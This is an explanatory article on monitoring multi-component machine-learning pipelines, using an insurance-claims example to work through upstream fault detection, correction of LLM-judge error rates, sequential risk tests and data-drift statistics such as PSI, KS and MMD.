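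*Operadic consistency* (2026) estimates a language model's accuracy from a consistency score computed on the model's outputs. A formula fitted to eleven models predicted the accuracy of a twelfth to within about 3.0 points on average. That test used known sets of questions, but a monitor usually has to estimate how accurate a known model is on new ones.

### Clean input and live input

Upstream faults can also distort an accuracy estimate. Shankar and Parameswaran describe reweighting, which assumes that accuracy within each group stays constant. In their example, a model that predicts which New York taxi riders will tip well is 80% accurate in the Financial District and 50% accurate in Midtown. If 100 new predictions come from the Financial District and 500 from Midtown, the estimated accuracy is (0.8 × 100 + 0.5 × 500)/600, or 55%.

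Leest and colleagues tested reweighting on a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. When customers really did listen less, the estimated F1 score was off by only 0.01. The researchers then simulated a failed join between two data tables, which set the recorded activity of half the customers to zero. Reweighting treated these customers as inactive, although they were still listening, and its error rose to 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming that nothing had changed.

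A team can look for such inherited faults by measuring a component's accuracy on both clean reference input and live input. To test the fusion step on clean input, the insurer could keep 500 old claims with known correct decisions and with damage scores and form fields that staff have checked by hand. To test it on live input, the insurer could sample recent claims and use whatever the image model and text reader actually delivered. Saving the old photos and forms and rerunning the whole pipeline on them isn't enough. As Wu and colleagues point out, a fixed test set does not fix a downstream model's input, because an updated upstream model turns the same photos into different scores.

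Suppose the fusion step normally decides 97% of the clean claims and 94% of the live claims correctly.

| | Live accuracy still 94% | Live accuracy down to 84% |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean accuracy still 97%** | No sign of a fault | Inherited fault, such as a text reader that drops digits |
| **Clean accuracy down to 87%** | A fault that current claims rarely trigger, or an outdated reference set | The fusion step's own fault, such as a bad update |

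The gap between clean and live accuracy shows the effect of upstream errors, which is normally about 3 points. If clean accuracy falls to 87% and live accuracy to 84%, the gap is unchanged, and a fault in the fusion step can explain the whole decline. If clean accuracy falls to 87% but live accuracy falls to 74%, the gap has grown to 13 points, and the insurer should also look for an upstream fault.

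A fault can look inherited from upstream components when they are working as before but live claims have become harder to decide, as may happen after a hailstorm or a price rise. To check, staff can correct the recent claims' scores and fields by hand and rerun the fusion step. If accuracy returns to about 97%, the upstream data were at fault. If it stays near 84%, the claims or the correct decisions have changed.

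The other situation arises from masking. If a fusion step loses its ability to repair misplaced decimal points, it will still do well on clean input, which contains none. The reference set should therefore include a separate group of claims with typical upstream errors left in.

Leest and colleagues estimate the effect of an upstream fault by reproducing it in labelled reference data. For example, if a join now fails for 40% of customers, they blank out the same columns in 40% of the reference rows, fill the gaps as the live pipeline would, and reweight the rows to match the current mix of customers. They then score the model against the known labels. Scoring it again without that fault estimates how much fixing the fault would improve performance. Across twelve public datasets with missing-data faults, the F1 estimates were off by 2.6 points on average, compared with 4.8 points when assuming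 no change.

They also simulated twelve weeks of the streaming service with five faults. In one week, a failed join affected many customers, but repairing it would have helped little. A changed payment mapping did more damage. In the last week, updating an old activity table would have lowered the F1 score. The method missed a sharp drop in week 8 that occurred even without the simulated faults. Engineers must also find a fault before they can copy it, and the experiments used no real incidents.

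### What component checks catch and miss

Component checks can reveal a fault while another component still masks it, so the insurer can fix the text reader before a second fault exposes its errors. The alarm also identifies a component, so staff know where to start looking. Some alarms will be for faults that barely affect the result, like the failed join in the streaming example.

Failures at the boundary between components are harder to catch because each component can pass its own test. If a text reader switches from euros to cents, it still passes its accuracy test, and the fusion step still passes when tested on clean input in euros. Only the fusion step's live accuracy falls. This looks like a fault inherited from upstream, but when every upstream component passes its own test, the problem may be in the format or units of the data passed between them.

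A component can also pass its test because the test measures the wrong thing. Wu and colleagues call this loss mismatch, where the upstream model's error measure ignores mistakes that matter downstream or penalises mistakes that don't. Suppose the insurer scores its text reader by the share of characters it reads correctly. On a form with 300 characters, a missing decimal point and a wrong letter in a street name each lower the score by a third of a percentage point, but the missing decimal point can multiply a claim by a hundred. Measuring the accuracy of the repair-cost field separately would distinguish the two mistakes.

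Small declines in several components can add up without any component crossing its alarm limit. If each of the four components is right on 99% of claims, errors are independent and any error spoils the result, the pipeline is right on 0.99⁴, or about 96%, of claims. If all four components fall to 96%, the pipeline's accuracy falls to about 85%, but no alarm goes off if each component's limit is set at 95%.

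### An 11-day failure and 150 incidents

*Compound AI System Reliability*, a workshop paper by Paul and Nandy (2026) at the machine-learning conference ICML, analyses 150 incidents in systems with several AI components, 97 from public records of open-source projects and 53 from companies. Paul and Nandy sorted the incidents into 23 failure modes in five categories: retrieval, generation, tools, orchestration (the control of the other components) and integration. In 51% of the incidents, the system kept producing wrong output that passed all health checks. People took 4.2 days on average to detect these silent failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.

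One retrieval-augmented generation system ran for 11 days before anyone noticed that its F1 score had fallen from 0.82 to 0.59. A rebuild of the document index had changed how the embeddings were normalised (normalising usually means rescaling them all to length 1). This shifted the similarity scores, so 40% of the top search results were irrelevant, and the language model wrote confident but wrong answers from them.

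The paper doesn't explain the mechanism in detail. Cosine similarity, the measure it names, depends only on the angle between two embeddings, so changing only their length would not affect it. But many search systems calculate the dot product, which equals cosine similarity only if both embeddings have length 1. Suppose a relevant document has a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the question and an irrelevant one has 0.6. If the new index stores the irrelevant document with length 2 while the other embeddings have length 1, its dot product is 1.2, and it ranks above the relevant document.

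Paul and Nandy conclude that component-level monitoring cannot detect this kind of failure. But the passing checks they list measured latency, error rate and uptime, and they mention none that measured the documents' relevance. If staff had judged the top ten results for 20 sample questions, they would have found about 80 irrelevant documents among 200. Comparing that count with a baseline could have exposed the fault, provided they tested the rebuilt index and not a saved copy of the old one.

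Another of their cases supports this reading. A company's indexing job switched to a new embedding model while the component that encodes questions kept the old one. Average cosine similarity fell from 0.78 to 0.41, and nine days passed before a user complained. A simple monitor on the retriever's scores could have shown the drop on the first day. Whether this counts as a boundary failure depends on where the team draws the boundary. The index and the question encoder might each pass a separate test, but a test of the whole retrieval component would cover the mismatch between them.

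The 150 incidents can't show how often component checks succeed. Paul and Nandy included only incidents that affected users or triggered an alert to on-call staff, so a fault that a routine check caught early might never enter the collection. Silent failures that nobody has yet discovered are also missing. Some details are doubtful too. In one incident, converting a threshold of 0.85 between two programming languages reportedly changed its last digits, and a test for exact equality then discarded 23% of results. But the two values printed in the paper are equal in the standard number format of both languages.

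The paper's figures for protective measures come from a separate experiment. Paul and Nandy built one system with six components, created one artificial fault for each of the 23 failure modes, and ran each fault 100 times with and without each measure.

| Measure | Effect in the test system |
|---|---|
| Circuit breakers, which cut off a failing component and send a fallback response | A fault reached 0.4 components on average, down from 3.8 (89% less) |
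| Quality gates, which check data between components | Caught 73% of silent failures |
| Separate computing resources for each component | A fault affected 28% of simultaneous requests, down from 78% (64% less) |
| Checks on the meaning of outputs | Caught 81% of errors that were valid in form |
| Strict data formats between components | 92% fewer integration failures |

Repeating the same 23 faults gives narrow margins of error, but it doesn't show how the measures would handle other faults or systems. The designers also knew the faults in advance, and the paper gives no false-alarm rate for the gates. Paul and Nandy's workshop slides describe the evaluation as a comparison of "matched incident cohorts", which could suggest evidence from real incidents, but the paper states that none of the experiments ran in live production.

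Average recovery time fell by 71%, from 28.7 minutes with unstructured monitoring alone to 8.4 minutes with three or more measures. Paul and Nandy call this baseline naive, since many teams at least retry failed requests automatically. Yet even with unstructured monitoring alone, systems recovered in under half an hour on average, while silent failures in the incident reports went unnoticed for days. Either the artificial faults were much easier to notice, or the recovery times exclude the time before detection, which makes up most of a silent failure's duration. In both cases, the 71% reduction is weak evidence of how much the measures would help with failures like the 11-day one.

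## Monitoring the final output of the whole system

End-to-end monitoring can reveal harm that occurs even though every component works as intended. Suppose the insurer's text reader leaves a field blank when its confidence is low, and the fusion step refers every claim with a blank field to a person. Both rules are sensible, but together they make customers who fill in the form by hand wait six weeks for their money, while everyone else waits two days. Component checks would not detect this delay, but a record of waiting times would if the insurer kept separate figures for handwritten forms.

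*Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners. One participant described a similar problem with decision rules, where a change can be technically valid and leave the system running normally, yet lead to the wrong action.

### Outcomes, audits, complaints and test claims

The most direct measure of quality is what happens after the decision, such as the garage's final bill or a successful appeal. These records cost little to collect, but bills for small repairs usually arrive before bills for large ones. The newest claims with known outcomes are therefore mostly easy ones, which makes accuracy look too high. The insurer can avoid this by comparing each month's claims at the same age, for example eight weeks after the decision.

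Broader outcomes, such as revenue or customer satisfaction, are harder to interpret. Practitioners told Leest and colleagues that they could rarely attribute a change in such figures to a model, because its effect was small and many other things changed at once. A model's accuracy and these broader outcomes can also move in opposite directions. Shankar and Parameswaran mention a recommender system that may get better at predicting comments while people spend less time viewing what it recommends.

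A system's own decisions can hide the outcomes needed to check them, as when it refuses a claim. Two of the seven focus groups reported using a holdout for such cases, which is a small share of cases where the model makes a prediction but nobody acts on it. The insurer could have human assessors decide 1% of the claims that the pipeline would refuse, and record their decisions. Two other groups said regulation or business risk ruled out a holdout.

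In an audit, people check a random sample of finished claims, including refused ones. This is expensive, and the result can be misleading if the sample isn't representative. Suppose the pipeline refuses 10% of claims, and the insurer audits 100 refused claims and 100 others, finding 10 errors in the first group and 4 in the second. The error rate in the sample is 7%, but weighting each group by its share of all claims gives 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 4%, or 4.6%.

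Auditors also miss errors. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) had two people independently look for defects in 80 conversations with a food-ordering agent, after removing all automatic scores to avoid biasing them. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, with 8 in common. Most of the disagreements were real defects that one of them had overlooked.

User corrections and complaints cost little to collect and often arrive quickly, but they come from people who have noticed an error and have a reason to report it. If the insurer underpays 20 of 1,000 customers and overpays another 20, perhaps 10 of the underpaid customers complain and none of the others do. The complaint rate is then 1%, but the error rate is 4%. Complaints can also fall because the complaint form has become harder to find. Not every team can collect such feedback, and one focus group said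 its product had no way for customers to give any.

The insurer can also insert test claims with known correct decisions into live traffic, marked so that no money is paid out. Unlike tests on stored data, these claims go through the components and settings currently in use, and staff can see at once whether the decision is correct. If a fault causes wrong decisions on 5% of ordinary claims, 60 representative test claims have a 95% chance of including at least one wrong decision (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). But if the fault affects only a new type of car, and no test claim involves one, the tests won't find it. Staff therefore have to keep the test claims up to date. They also have to exclude them from business statistics and make sure that the marking doesn't change how the pipeline handles them.

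### Correcting an imperfect judge

A language model used as a judge can read every claim and decision letter within seconds and mark each letter as acceptable or faulty. This costs far less than an audit, but the share of letters it flags differs from the true share of faulty ones. Its sensitivity is the share of faulty letters that it flags, and its specificity is the share of good letters that it passes. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the observed rate combines correctly flagged failures with false alarms:

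observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Papers that estimate accuracy instead of a failure rate count a correct answer as the positive result, which swaps sensitivity and specificity.

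*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) provides realistic values. GPT-5.4 had to decide whether pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers were similar. It recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs, a sensitivity of 0.871, and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a specificity of 0.968. Suppose the insurer's judge is equally good at finding faulty letters and flags 100 of 1,000:

(0.10 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.871 + 0.968 − 1) = 0.068 / 0.839 ≈ 0.081

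About 81 letters are therefore faulty. The judge caught about 71 of them, missed 10 and wrongly flagged 29 good ones. With these error rates, the judge overstates the failure rate when fewer than about 20% of letters are faulty and understates it when more are.

The corrected figure is uncertain because sensitivity and specificity are estimated from a calibration set of human-labelled items. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that accounts for this. For the insurer, it runs from about 2% to 12%. More than three quarters of the variance comes from having only 94 good letters to measure specificity. When failures are rare, most of the labelling effort should go into good letters. By the paper's rule, the insurer would label about five good letters for every faulty one.

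People could instead label 164 randomly chosen letters, the same number as in the calibration set, and estimate the failure rate directly. The margin would be about 4 percentage points, slightly narrower than the judge's 5. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches in general, assuming that the judge can read an unlimited number of items. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, it gives the more precise estimate only for true rates between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between chatbot answers, was good enough to beat human labelling alone, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

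Correcting a model's judgments with too few calibration labels can make the results worse. When Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to rank six chatbots, its raw judgments gave the correct order in 86% of trials and the corrected ones in only 46%. With four times as many calibration labels, the corrected judgments gave the correct order in 75% of trials, compared with 61% for the raw ones.

The main advantage of a judge in monitoring is that the insurer can reuse its calibration. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the correction remains valid when the failure rate changes, so the insurer doesn't need new labels every week.

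### How far judge errors vary

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested what happens when a judge's sensitivity and specificity change. He summarises a judge's quality as J = sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is the denominator of the correction formula. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. For GPT-5.4 in the example above, J is 0.84. In Fiedler's main tests, which used mathematics and biology questions, J ranged from 0.09 to 0.67.

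When Mistral Large judged answers to the biology questions, J was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3's, although Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate.

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3 (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judgments | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with one calibration for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with a separate calibration for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
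| PPI++ with a separate calibration for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Reusing one calibration made the error much larger, because the formula divides any mismatch by a small J. PPI++ starts from the accuracy that people measured on labelled answers and adjusts it by the change in the judge's scores, with a smaller adjustment for a worse judge. It was the only method that got the direction of the difference right, although it overstated the lead threefold. An insurer that replaces its letter-writing model could make the same mistake if it kept the old calibration, because the judge may be better at spotting the old model's errors than the new one's. The insurer should label some of the new model's letters before comparing the two models.

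No correction works for a judge that never flags anything. Its sensitivity is 0 and its specificity is 1, so the formula becomes 0/0. In one batch of 100 conversations studied by Zhang, Wang and Lei, the automatic gate flagged none, while human review confirmed 23 defects.

The gate missed defects mostly because of how the system used the judge. The judge noted suspected faults in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of these notes concerned order confirmations or the contents of the shopping cart. But it could score only three qualities, and it filed 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". The gate ignored these scores and reacted only to crashes, missing replies and violations of a few fixed rules. The conversations were generated for testing and included many difficult situations, so the gate might miss a smaller share of the defects in ordinary traffic. Test claims with known faults would have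 shown in the first week that the gate wasn't using the judge's scores.

### Small groups disappear in the total

Suppose the pipeline decides 90% of claims correctly, and then its accuracy falls to 60% on the 5% of claims that involve a new type of car. Overall accuracy becomes

0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 60% = 88.5%

To calculate how many checked claims the insurer needs to notice this, let p₀ be the old accuracy and p₁ the new one. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the change), the usual normal approximation is

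n = (1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₀ − p₁)²

This assumes that the insurer knows the old accuracy exactly. If it has to estimate that too, it needs a sample from each period.

| | Accuracy before and after | Labels, old accuracy known | Labels per period, both estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 90% and 88.5% | about 3,300 | about 6,700 |
| Affected group only | 90% and 60% | about 12 | about 32 |

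The normal approximation is poor for samples as small as 12. An exact binomial calculation gives 16, which is still far fewer than 3,300. A random sample of 3,300 claims would contain about 165 from the affected group, ten times as many as necessary, but the total obscures their errors unless someone looks at the group separately.

The insurer rarely knows which group a fault will affect. If it tests 20 groups of equal size at the 5% level, it should expect about one false alarm per round even when nothing is wrong. Testing each group at the 0.25% level (5% divided by 20) prevents most of these, and by the same approximation raises the number of labels per group only from about 12 to 20. That makes about 400 labels, still far fewer than 3,300. However, the method works only if one of the chosen groups matches the claims affected by the fault. A fault that affects photos taken at night will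 stay hidden if the insurer groups its claims only by type of car.

Four of the seven focus groups tracked figures by segment, such as country or type of customer. In one case, predictions shifted in every segment but in different ways, which suggested an internal fault. The cause was an outage in an upstream system.

### Checking a running error rate again and again

These sample sizes apply to a single test, but monitoring requires repeated tests. If the insurer tested a new sample every week at a 5% false-alarm rate and the pipeline never got worse, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. If the insurer instead added each week's claims to one growing sample and retested it, false alarms would accumulate more slowly because the tests would share data, but the chance of at least one would still exceed 5%.

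Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a test that allows any number of looks. It tracks the risk, meaning the average of a chosen error measure. If a wrong decision counts as 1 and a correct one as 0, the risk is simply the error rate. For the insurer, the method would work like this:

1. Check 1,000 claims from a normal period. If 10% of the decisions are wrong, calculate an upper confidence bound on the true error rate, for example 12.5%.
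2. Choose how much deterioration is acceptable, for example 5 percentage points. The alarm limit is then 17.5%.
3. After each newly checked claim, update a lower confidence bound on the average error rate since monitoring began.
4. Raise an alarm when this lower bound exceeds 17.5%.

An ordinary lower bound is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. Podkopaev and Ramdas use a confidence sequence, which is wider but holds at all sample sizes simultaneously. If the error rate stays within the accepted range, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most a chosen value δ, such as 5%, however often the insurer checks. The guarantee also covers gradual change, because the test is based on the running risk, the average of the expected errors on all claims so far.

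They tested the method on image classifiers by feeding them altered pictures. With handwritten digits and a tolerance of 10 percentage points, only moving the digit within the picture consistently raised an alarm. Blurring the digit or drawing a zigzag over it did not, although these changes look worse to a person. With photographs, only the densest of three levels of artificial fog consistently harmed performance. A test for any change in the images could have raised an alarm in all these cases.

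The method treats every change within the tolerance as harmless, including the fall in accuracy to 88.5%, an error rate of 11.5%. The insurer would have to run it separately on the affected group, where the error rate is 40%. The method also needs correct answers for a representative sample of claims, though these may arrive late.

After a long normal period, the running average responds slowly to a rise in errors. If 10,000 checked claims had an error rate of 10% and the rate then rises to 20%, the running average reaches 15% only after another 10,000 claims. To address this, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm whenever any of these tests does. False alarms will then eventually occur, but the average time before the first is guaranteed to be at least 1/δ steps. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops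 another method for detecting such changes and shows that its expected delay is shorter for larger increases in error. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) addresses the case where correct answers are unavailable, to which the impossibility result of Garg and colleagues applies.

### From a drop in quality to its cause

Even a reliable alarm on the final output doesn't show which component failed. One team in the focus groups spent two weeks tracing a rise in false positives to a configuration change at the start of its data processing.

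In their three-stage plan, Shankar and Parameswaran propose starting with the final quality measure and inspecting components only after it drops, instead of reacting to every drift alarm.

In the first stage, the system estimates current accuracy from the correct answers that have arrived, and uses reweighting to estimate accuracy where answers are missing. For example, if 90% of decisions were correct on 400 claims with known outcomes, and the reweighted estimate for 600 others is 85%, the combined estimate is 87%. In the second stage, engineers trace a prediction back through stored inputs and outputs to see which components broke their usual patterns. In the third stage, a program ranks combinations of components and data columns by how many standard deviations they are from their recent average. It multiplies these scores along the path back from the final output, so a component with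 a normal score lowers the rank of everything upstream of it.

Shankar and Parameswaran describe two faults at a company with about 20 prediction tasks. In one, the job that updated user data had not run for weeks, and the model did badly for people who had recently signed up. Engineers noticed the problem when accuracy dropped, and traced it to the job through a growing share of empty values. In the other, a new version of the app had no working sound. Most drift tests raised alarms for every column, which didn't help the engineers find the fault, but the columns about sound had the highest error scores. These are two successes at one company, and the paper doesn't report how often the ranking pointed to the wrong component.

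The search starts when the final measure drops, so a masked fault doesn't trigger it. A fault in a small group doesn't trigger it either, unless the company tracks that group separately. The ranking is also less reliable when a component passes on bad data that looks normal, because the component's low score draws attention away from the real source upstream.

Shankar and Parameswaran's prototype, mltrace, recorded the inputs and outputs of each run and let engineers trace results back through them, but its library of ready-made checks was unfinished. Parts of the plan have since become common, though usually as separate tools. Two of the seven focus groups had automatically generated maps of how data flowed through their processing steps, and most of the others traced faults by hand. One participant said the team recorded every configuration version, but nobody automatically matched them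 with sudden changes in the data. Leest and colleagues address part of the third stage by copying a fault into reference data to estimate how much a repair would help.

Naveed and colleagues found that tools had largely automated detection and reporting by 2026, but investigation and repair still depended heavily on people. Of the 78 sources in their review that presented a method or tool, 45 did not formally evaluate it, 24 tested it offline or under controlled conditions, and nine evaluated it in live production.

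## Detecting shifts in the data passed between components

A fault that barely changes the final output may still be visible in the data that one component passes to the next. If the insurer's text reader starts to misplace decimal points, the repair costs it sends to the fusion step look different from last month's, even if the fusion step corrects most of the errors. The insurer can compare the two sets of costs within days because it doesn't need to know the correct answers. The comparison can show that the data have changed, but not whether the change does any harm.

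### From a stored baseline to an alarm

The usual tool is a two-sample test. It calculates how probable a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if both samples came from the same distribution. The insurer could use one like this:

1. Choose an edge, meaning a connection between two components. One example is the damage score that the image model sends to the fusion step.
2. Store a baseline sample, such as 5,000 scores from a period when staff had checked that the pipeline worked well.
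3. If each item is a long list of numbers, such as an embedding, reduce it to a shorter list.
4. Compare a recent window, such as last week's scores, with the baseline.
5. After an alarm, look at the items that differ most from the baseline.

The window should cover whole weeks if claims on Sundays differ from claims on Mondays. Even then, Naveed and colleagues report that practitioners struggle to tell real drift from seasonal variation and noise. One remedy is to measure how much normal data vary. In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) compared 20 batches of normal data with the full normal dataset and used the average distance as their unit for measuring shift. Because they drew the batches at random from one pool, this unit does not reflect ordinary differences from week to week. The insurer would get a more realistic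 unit by comparing normal weeks with each other.

### Two tests worked by hand

Banks use the population stability index, or PSI, to check whether loan applicants still resemble the people whose data they used to build a model. It divides the values into B bands and compares the recent share in each band, pⱼ, with the baseline share, p₀ⱼ:

PSI = Σⱼ (pⱼ − p₀ⱼ) · ln(pⱼ / p₀ⱼ)

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, or KS test, needs no bands. F(x) is the share of recent values at or below x, and F₀(x) is the same share in the baseline. The test uses the largest gap between them:

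KS = maxₓ |F(x) − F₀(x)|

In this example, the insurer has chosen the bands so that each contains a fifth of the baseline scores.

| Damage scores | Baseline | Last week | Contribution to PSI | Gap in cumulative shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest band | 20% | 15% | 0.0144 | 0.05 |
| Second band | 20% | 17% | 0.0049 | 0.08 |
| Middle band | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0.08 |
| Fourth band | 20% | 23% | 0.0042 | 0.05 |
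| Highest band | 20% | 25% | 0.0112 | 0 |

The PSI is about 0.035 and the largest gap is 0.08, although a KS test on the individual scores might find a slightly larger gap inside a band.

Whether these values justify an alarm depends on the number of recent scores, n. If nothing has changed, n × PSI approximately follows a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, where B is the number of bands. With five bands, it exceeds 9.5 only 5% of the time. Here n × PSI is 6.9 for 200 recent scores and 35 for 1,000. With 5,000 baseline scores, the KS limit is about 0.098 for 200 recent scores and 0.047 for 1,000. Both tests therefore trigger an alarm only for the larger sample.

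Many banks instead use fixed limits from a 1994 book by Edward Lewis. A PSI below 0.10 requires no action, and one above 0.25 may mean rebuilding the model. In *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023) simulated applying these limits to samples of different sizes. With ten bands and 50 people, the PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of trials in which nothing had changed. Chance alone produces an average PSI of roughly (B − 1)/n for B bands and n people, which here is 0.18. With 500 people and a moderate real shift, for which the true PSI was 0.10, it reached 0.25 in only 0.03% of trials. A precise estimate should stay well below 0.25 in that case, so a bank using only the upper limit would ignore a moderate shift however much data it had.

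### Tests for embeddings and other long lists

A form with 14 fields needs 14 KS tests, which leads to extra false alarms, just as testing many groups of claims does. The remedy in both cases is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of tests, here giving 0.36% per field. The correction also makes small shifts harder to detect.

Testing each field separately also misses changes in how fields relate to each other. If a faulty join attached every damage score to the wrong claim, the separate distributions of scores and repair costs would stay the same, so only a test that examines both values together could find the fault.

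Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, is one such test. It uses a kernel k, a function that gives a similarity near 1 for two nearly identical items and near 0 for two very different ones. If x and x′ are old items and y and y′ are new ones, then

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)]

where E means the average over all pairs. Suppose the average similarity is 0.60 between old items, 0.62 between new items, and 0.55 between an old and a new one. MMD² is then 0.60 + 0.62 − 1.10 = 0.12. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, showed that with suitable kernels the true value is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

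An MMD² estimate from samples is rarely exactly zero, even when the data has not shifted, so the monitor needs a threshold. It can mix the old and new items, split them at random into two groups, recalculate MMD², and repeat this many times. It raises an alarm if the original MMD² is higher than 95% of the values from the random splits.

The calculation compares every item with every other, so doubling the number of samples quadruples the computation. *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026) tested an approximation that needs much less computation, using groups of 500 artificial embeddings of 768 numbers each. The approximation led to the same decisions as the exact method whether drift was absent, mild or severe. This is encouraging, but the test covered only these three artificial cases.

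A monitor can also train a classifier to tell old data from new. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes a method in which the monitor labels old items 0 and new items 1, shuffles them, trains a classifier on one part and measures its accuracy on the rest. If nothing has changed, the classifier can only guess, and its accuracy on n held-out items has a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/(4n). With 400 held-out items, the standard deviation is 2.5 percentage points, so an accuracy of 56% is 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, and guessing would produce a result at least that high less than 1% of the time. Staff can then look at the items that the classifier most confidently labelled as new. Items used for training can't also be used for the test, which is a drawback when data are scarce.

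*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared such methods on handwritten digits and small photographs. The simulated shifts included adding noise, rotating images and removing part of a class. The table shows the share of shifts each method detected.

| Method | 100 new images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS test on each pixel value | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| KS test on each output probability of an image classifier | 47% | 70% | 79% |
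| MMD on images compressed by an untrained network | 43% | 61% | Not tested |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The classifier's output probabilities worked best overall, and a pipeline with a classifier already calculates them. The averages behind this result include some very small shifts. With 100 images, this method detected 70% of large changes in rotation, position and zoom, but only 7% of cases in which one digit or object had become rarer.

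Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran five detectors over 30 simulated days on census data with 14 features. The PSI, with ten bands and a limit of 0.2, raised false alarms on all 30 days when each day had 50 records, on about 12 days when each had 150, and on fewer than two when each had 200. When the ages in the data gradually increased, the KS test raised an alarm on up to 90% of the affected days, while MMD almost never did. MMD probably missed the change because it measured distances over all 14 features together, and the change in age was small compared with the variation in the other 13.

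Singh also concludes that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the detailed results show identical counts with and without it at every sample size. The uncorrected KS test averaged at most 0.4 false alarms in 30 days, whereas testing even a single feature at the 5% level should produce about 1.5. Perhaps the software had already applied a correction. A test's speed and alarms may also depend on how a library implements it, so *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares the same test across several monitoring libraries.

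### Why a shift shrinks on its way downstream

The choice of which edge to monitor affects how much of a shift is left to detect. Total variation distance measures the difference between two distributions as the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

Let P and Q be the old and new distributions of a component's input, and let K be the component. KP and KQ are then the distributions of its output. The data-processing inequality states that

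D(KP, KQ) ≤ D(P, Q)

for total variation distance and a whole family of related measures. The component may act randomly, but it has to work the same way in both periods. The reason is simple. Anyone who can tell old from new by looking at the output can do equally well with the input, by running the component on it first.

Suppose damage scores are normally distributed with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 20, and a rule escalates every claim scoring above 80 to a person. The mean then rises to 50. In standard deviations from the old mean, the distribution has moved from N(0,1) to N(0.5,1), and the escalation limit is 2.

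The two curves cross halfway between their averages, at 0.25. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the total variation distance between the scores is

2Φ(0.25) − 1 ≈ 0.20

An escalation decision has only two possible values, so the distance there is the change in the share of escalated claims. That share rises from 2.3% to 6.7%, a distance of about 0.04. The rule discards most of the difference because it treats scores of 45 and 55 the same way.

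To detect the change with 80% power at the 5% level, assuming a known baseline, the insurer needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.5² ≈ 32 scores

The corresponding formula for a change in a share gives about 130 decisions, and an exact binomial calculation gives about 150. An insurer with 20 claims a day would reach 32 claims in about two days, but would need about a week to reach 130 to 150. The figure of 32 applies to a test for a change in the average. A KS test, which is sensitive to any change in the distribution, would need more.

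The inequality applies to a component's complete input. The fusion step receives form fields as well as damage scores, so its recommendations can shift while the scores stay the same. A larger divergence doesn't always make a shift easier to detect. A classifier's output probabilities can't diverge more than the pixels it calculated them from, yet Rabanser and colleagues detected shifts more often in the probabilities. Pixels vary in thousands of ways unrelated to the shift, and with a few hundred images this variation hides the shift. A compact output near the start of the pipeline, such as the damage score, is often a good place to test.

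The inequality also fails if the component itself changes. When an updated text reader starts writing sums in cents, the scanned forms look the same as before, and the divergence first appears in the reader's output. A monitor that covers only the pipeline's incoming photos and forms would miss it. The insurer therefore needs to test every component's output for shifts. If an output has clearly shifted more than the component's complete input, the component has changed.

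### Shifts that do no harm

The main objection to these tests is that they also detect changes that don't matter, especially in large samples. Rabanser and colleagues found a shift between the original training and test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The sixes in the training images leaned slightly further to the right. The probability of such a difference by chance was about 3 in 10 billion, but it did not noticeably harm the classifier. In another experiment, a classifier learned to recognise objects photographed from one side and was then given pictures of the other side. The tests detected the change, but the classifier remained as accurate.

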